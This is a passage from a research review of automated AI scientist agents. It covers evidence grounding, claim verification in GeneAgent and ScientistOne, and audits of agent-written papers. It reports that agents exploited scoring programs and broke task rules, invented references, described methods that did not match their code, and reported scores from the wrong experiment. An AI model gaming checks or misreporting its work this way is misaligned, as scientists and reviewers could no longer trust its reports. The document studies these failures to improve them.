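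The data support a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that scaffold engineering alone can't fix the problem. They compared only two scaffolds, ReAct and a loop that uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. Both run one agent with the same tools, and differ mainly in how the model writes its calls. The models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the models varied much more than the scaffolds, most of the differences in results will come from the models. The study had no sub-agents, separate planner or independent checker, so it doesn't test whether those would help.

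Another part of the study is more informative about splitting the work. The researchers saved successful and failed runs, then started new runs from partway through them, replaying the earlier tool calls so that the new agent began with the same history and experiment state. This is roughly what an agent would receive if another agent had done the first part of the job perfectly and passed on everything.

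Giving agents the first one or two steps of a successful run raised their success rate in procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning model. In identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run, up to the last step or two.

This suggests that correct early steps are of limited use if the hard part is interpreting the results. If so, better hand-offs would help a simulation pipeline more than a problem like the ions. A different split, such as giving each candidate ion to a separate agent, might still help.

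Some evidence also suggests that a scaffold can change how agents handle hypotheses. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports that an agent with only a planning component went from hypotheses to tests to evidence and then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever writing down a belief and updating it. The paper's own scaffold requires the agent to record each hypothesis with a probability and to tie every change to a specific piece of evidence. Agents using it went through the whole cycle, including belief updates. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) proposes a similar scaffold, which tracks unresolved conflicts and uses them to choose what to investigate next.

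A scaffold that requires belief updates will produce more of them in the record. To show that the updates matter, researchers would have to compare how often the final conclusions are right with and without the requirement.

### Newer models still favour what they already know

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether more recent models base their answers on the data. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell datasets, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made versions of the data in which the evidence was intact, missing or reversed to support a different option. A statistical check confirmed that each edit had worked. They tested single coding agents without web access.

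| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

An answer counts as evidence-grounded if the agent is right on the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is missing, and switches to the new answer when the evidence is reversed. The three Claude models averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on this measure.

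One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The usual answer is PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the data. The agent detected that the gene was missing but still chose PECAM1 as the only option left. In 35% of the Claude runs with missing evidence, the agent reported that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those runs it still gave the original answer.

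This happened partly because the agents had to choose an option and could often do so by eliminating the others. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" made the Claude agents give the original answer less than half as often, without changing their accuracy on intact data.

The format doesn't explain why the Claude agents kept the original answer in 30% of runs with reversed evidence, even though the data clearly favoured another option. In most of these runs the agent never mentioned a conflict, so there is no sign that it suspected an error in the data, as a scientist might when data contradict a textbook. Agents were only slightly more likely to accept reversals that looked biologically ordinary (67%, compared with 61% overall).

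Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the cause. In ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing. With data, their accuracy hardly changed, so they could still do the analysis. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 93% of runs with the coded names, compared with 58% with the original names.

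The agents had the right data and could analyse it, but the models' memory still influenced many of the answers, which weakens the argument that looking things up prevents hallucination. An agent that reports PECAM1 as a finding from a dataset without PECAM1 makes an unsupported claim, even though the biology is correct. The risk is greatest when new data contradict what is well known, which is also when a discovery is most likely.

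The test was small, used artificial reversed datasets, and varied the scaffold little. Claude Sonnet 5 followed reversed evidence in 67% of runs in Biomni, an agent built for biology, and in 52% in the general coding agent Claude Code. But Biomni ran each question only once, so the gap could be due to chance.

Newer agents can produce useful results even when they use evidence poorly. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) turned published machine-learning papers into tasks with measurable goals and ran recent models on ten of them. The agents beat the researchers' reproduction of the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they could start from that method, and in 74% when they had to design one from scratch. The scores included tests on data the agents hadn't seen, which makes it harder to succeed by exploiting the visible test.

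Machine learning is well suited to this, because an experiment can show within hours whether a method works. A method that performs well gets a good score even if the agent's explanation of why it works is wrong. With the cooled mice, by contrast, the result was itself an explanation, and no test score could have revealed that Kosmos had overinterpreted a difference of one percentage point.

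## Can checking each claim against a recorded source remove the remaining errors?

Unsupported statements often reach an agent's report because no step compares them with the evidence. Two research systems add such a step. GeneAgent, from the US National Institutes of Health, writes a draft and then looks up its claims in databases. ScientistOne, from Google, attaches a source to each claim before writing the text.

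### GeneAgent: looking up the claims in a draft

Experiments in biology often produce a list of genes that became more or less active together. Gene-set analysis tries to name the biological process that the genes share. A language model can do this from memory, but it may give genes functions they don't have. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, added a checking procedure to GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 reads the list of genes and writes a process name and a few paragraphs about what the genes do.
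2. It turns the name into claims, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a process called RTK signalling.
3. A verification agent queries databases with the gene symbols in each claim. It compares the results with the claim, marks the claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and writes a report with the evidence.
4. GPT-4 uses this report to keep or change the name, and adjusts the analysis to match.
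5. The verification agent checks the claims in the adjusted analysis and checks the name again.
6. GPT-4 writes the final name and analysis from the second report.

The verification agent can access 18 databases. A language model still interprets the records, but the records don't come from GPT-4's memory. The agent should therefore repeat fewer of the draft's mistakes than a model that only rereads its own answer.

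Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names. When a set came from a database that GeneAgent could query, they blocked the route to the answer. The table gives the average similarity in meaning between the generated and correct names, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
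| NeST (cancer proteins) | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average gain was only about 0.02. The difference was clearer among the best answers, where GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9 and GPT-4 produced 104. Many of the weaker names were too broad rather than false. Both systems used the same model and the same initial prompt, but only GeneAgent could query databases. The gain may therefore come from the extra information, and an agent that looked up the genes before writing might have done as well.

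GeneAgent extracted 15,903 claims and could check all but 0.4% of them. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and gave no clear verdict on 7%. The claims it couldn't fully support came from 794 gene sets, and it revised its output for 703 of these.

Human reviewers examined 132 of GeneAgent's verdicts, from ten gene sets, and judged 122 (92%) correct. They checked whether each verdict followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so the figure is little indication of whether that evidence was complete. Wang and colleagues found that GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases had too little information, and approved wrong names after querying an unsuitable database. Both kinds of wrong verdict can still follow logically from the retrieved evidence.

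The researchers also tried to measure hallucination by having GPT-4 list processes for the MSigDB gene sets. They counted a process as correct if g:Profiler, a standard analysis program, also found it. With GeneAgent's verification reports in the prompt, 80.7% of the processes matched, compared with 56.0% without any gene descriptions. However, GeneAgent itself consults g:Profiler, so some of the matches may be copied from its output.

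Checking claims one by one can also miss what a draft leaves out. GeneAgent named one set of 49 mouse genes "cytosolic ribosome", but the set also contained genes for the ribosomes inside mitochondria, which this name doesn't cover.

### ScientistOne: a source for every claim

ScientistOne carries out a whole project, from reading the literature to writing a paper. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, designed it around a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim needs a provenance record, a stored link to the place it came from, and the required source depends on the claim:

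| Type of claim | Example | What must support it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier paper showed X | A real paper that fits the description |
| Numerical | The method scores 87.3% | A recorded output, such as a log line |
| Methodological | The model has three layers | The code that implements it |
| Conclusion | The method beats the baseline by 5% | Other supported claims from which it follows |

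The system works in three stages. The first, the Problem Investigator, starts from two to four papers and follows their references and citations through the Semantic Scholar database to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidate papers. A language model narrows these to about 500. Sub-agents then read up to 100 of them in full and take notes for a research brief. ScientistOne draws its references from this search rather than from the model's memory.

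In the discovery stage, agents develop several ideas in parallel. Each agent writes code, and a separate program scores every attempt. The system continues with the most successful ideas, then picks the best solution that doesn't appear to break the task's rules. It also removes parts of that solution to measure what they contribute.

The writing stage begins with an outline instead of finished prose:

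1. A model writes the outline and tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experimental log, an entry in a score file or a cited paper.
2. Ordinary code checks that the sources exist and that the reported score matches the best run.
3. A model looks for contradictions, exaggerations and missing comparisons.
4. A model rewrites the outline to fix these problems. Steps 2 to 4 can run twice.
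5. Further model calls turn the outline into the sections of a paper.
6. The Claim Verifier compares the claims in the finished text with their sources, because an accurate outline can still become an inaccurate sentence. A model then corrects or removes the claims that fail.

The Claim Verifier accepts a number if it is within 5% of the number in the log. For a citation, a language model reads the cited paper's abstract and judges whether it supports the claim. For a description of the method, the verifier measures how much the description's wording overlaps with the log.

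### An audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four open-source systems. AI Scientist-v2 searches a tree of experiments, then passes the results to a separate writing process. AutoResearchClaw is a fixed 23-stage pipeline. DeepScientist is a single agent, and AI-Researcher is a team with separate agents for surveying literature, coding and writing. All five ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

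Each system worked three times on each of five computing problems, such as copying data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. That gave 15 papers per system. The audit asked four questions about each paper:

- **Score:** does the submitted code produce the reported score when someone runs it again?
- **Rules:** does the code solve the task, or does it exploit the scoring program?
- **References:** does each cited work exist?
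- **Method:** does the code do what the paper describes?

Language models judged the rules and the method by majority vote. The score check covers 12 papers per system because one task's score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Score reproduced | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
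| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne came first or joint first on every check. Its lead over the best competitor on any single check was small, and the difference between 14 and 12 matching papers could easily be chance. It stands out because each of the others did badly on at least one check.

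### Retrieved and remembered references

Whether a system invented references depended on where it got them, not on how many agents it had. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 took their references from database searches and invented none. AI-Researcher divided its work among specialised agents, including one for surveying literature, but it still wrote references from the model's memory, and almost one in ten of them didn't exist.

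DeepScientist had access to Semantic Scholar and other databases and was instructed to find references through them, but it never called any of them while writing its 15 papers. It wrote every reference from memory, and 21% were false, including one that listed its authors as "Smith, J. and Doe, A."

AutoResearchClaw also searched databases. Its three false references were the same entry repeated in three papers, and a person probably introduced the mistake. The software includes a hand-made list of important papers, and one entry has the wrong title. The pipeline added this entry automatically whenever the topic seemed to fit.

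These results support the argument for lookup, but the audit tested only whether each reference exists, not whether the cited paper supports the claim attached to it. ScientistOne's verifier tries to check that support, but it uses only the abstract, which often leaves out the detail a claim depends on.

### Errors between coding and writing

AutoResearchClaw shows how dividing work can cause false statements. It writes code in stages 10 to 13 and the paper in stages 16 to 23. The writing agent receives information about the experiments but not the code's logic, so it makes up names and descriptions for the method. Only 3 of its 15 papers described their code correctly.

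One paper described a method called STAR for ordering database transactions. According to the paper, STAR encoded conflicts as bits, estimated costs with a fast approximation and spread the most contested transactions evenly. The code instead used ordinary Python sets, ran the full simulation every time and grouped transactions differently. Yet the reported score of 3,311 was within about 3% of the 3,214 the auditors got when they reran the code, so a reader who checked only the score would have found little wrong.

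AI Scientist-v2 passed too much information to its writing model, which received summaries from all four stages of the experiments and often took a score from the wrong one. In one case, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an experiment with part of the method removed. Mix-ups like this caused four of the system's seven score failures. They didn't always make the system look better, since one paper reported a score lower than the real one.

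These hand-offs differ from those in ChemGraph, where short summaries helped small models by keeping irrelevant text out of the final step. An energy calculation can be summarized as a single number, but a summary of a program has to preserve what the program does, and a summary of many experiments has to preserve which result belongs to which version.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in another system's work. In *Beyond the Text*, they examined 96 projects by an automated research system called AutoSOTA, each with a report and code. In 28 of them, the code didn't match the report or had a related fault, such as using test data during training. They could reproduce the reported numbers in only 33 projects. The others often failed because files were missing or the evaluation code was broken. Eight of the 33 still had a mismatch or a related fault, so reproducing the numbers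 doesn't confirm that the report describes what was done.

Shen and colleagues also built an automatic auditor, ReAgent, which reads the code and runs the experiments. It judged both the code and the results correctly for 71% of the projects, twice the rate of a general coding agent on the same model, but too low to replace human review.

### A real number in the wrong place

A provenance record also has to point to the right result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. A language model had judged the integrity of all 135 papers and passed only 21. A second model judged 30 of the papers and passed twice as many of them as the first, so the exact pass rate depends heavily on the judge.

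The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. By the definitions used here, most of these errors were misattributions rather than fabrications.

This makes a simple search for the number almost useless as a check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appears 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration file setting, not a result.

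Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the surrounding words. If $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ is the set around a matching number in the files, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

The program then changes the number's last digits slightly to create up to ten false values, and searches the files for those too. It certifies the original only if $s$ is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every false value. This guards against certifying a number only because the files contain so many similar numbers that almost any value would match.

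Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were correctly sourced. But it certified only about a quarter of the results it examined, and most of the others were also correctly sourced. A failed check is therefore a reason for a person to review the result, not evidence of an error. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 confirmed more of the correctly sourced numbers but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

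ScientistOne avoids part of this problem because its writer cites a specific log line for each number. In its 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the cited line, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms. However, the check compares only values, not what they mean, and its 5% margin is wide for these tasks. On the cloud-copying problem, the best solutions from ScientistOne and DeepScientist cost 618.08 and 620.09, a difference of 0.3%, so a number from the wrong run could easily pass. The audit's re-runs were stricter, but they covered only each paper's main score.

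### What the verifier missed

The one ScientistOne paper that did not match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. The verifier may have missed this because it compares method descriptions with an experimental log kept by an agent, not directly with the code. If the log contained the same exaggeration, the claim would have passed.

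Vague overstatement is even harder to catch. Some ScientistOne papers called their results "near-optimal", which no one can check against a log unless someone has calculated the optimum. An automated reviewer scored three ScientistOne papers on the same task at 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to exaggerations that the verifier didn't catch. The reviewer ran on a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that wrote the papers, and model graders have missed serious errors in other tests.

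The Claim Verifier has rules for numbers, citations and methods, but none for conclusions. Instead, a model reviews the conclusions in the outline, and Meng and colleagues list checking them properly as an open problem. In Kosmos, where every statement has a citation, conclusions that combined several results were the least reliable. Linking statements to sources may therefore help least with the ones that most need checking.

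The audit probably overstates ScientistOne's reliability, because the system's designers also wrote the standard and ran the tests. People confirmed the reported failures in scores, rules and references, but nobody searched systematically for failures the audit had missed. It missed at least one, in a ScientistOne paper that exploited a gap in a scoring program by rearranging data within a table. Only one of five model judges flagged the exploit, so it isn't counted among the rule violations. The audit also left out a DeepScientist paper with the same exploit, but counted one from AI-Researcher.

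The July announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives the "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" as an example of what the competing systems got wrong. The original paper reports the phrase in both AI-Researcher's and ScientistOne's work. The announcement also describes ScientistOne, under its new name, as an experimental prototype.

The other systems weren't designed for these tasks, and adapting them caused some of their failures. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed extra files that were missing when the auditors ran them again. AI Scientist-v2 was designed to train machine-learning models, and its instructions encouraged the experiments that the audit counted as rule violations. The researchers also changed how they selected its final code without regenerating the papers, which made mismatches between the two more likely. They advise against comparing it with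 the others on rules and method but consider its score results valid, although the change in code selection could have affected those too.

The tasks were also unusually easy to check because a program could score every solution, whereas a biology project may depend on a laboratory experiment that nobody can easily repeat. The audit also didn't include a version of ScientistOne without its verifier. The clean references can be traced to the literature search, but without that comparison it isn't clear how much of the rest comes from the final check and how much from tagging claims before writing.

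### What scientists want to check themselves

Researchers who use these agents want to inspect more than the claims in a report. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). Several said they compare an agent's answers with the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a preferred hypothesis.

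The interviews also suggest that researchers need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for, and which files it opened. A complete log can show the last two. Omitted sources are harder to detect, because a claim checker checks only what is in the report. If an agent never finds the trial of AB-40, every sentence in its report on X-40 could have a valid source and the reader would still get the wrong impression.

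According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents*, Ai2 called the interviews exploratory and not a survey of scientific opinion. The participants disagreed about which tasks to hand over to AI. One biologist wouldn't use it to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw it as useful for writing routine descriptions of methods and results. Ai2 proposes testing whether agents overlook contradictory evidence when they review literature, but it hasn't yet developed such a test with scientists.
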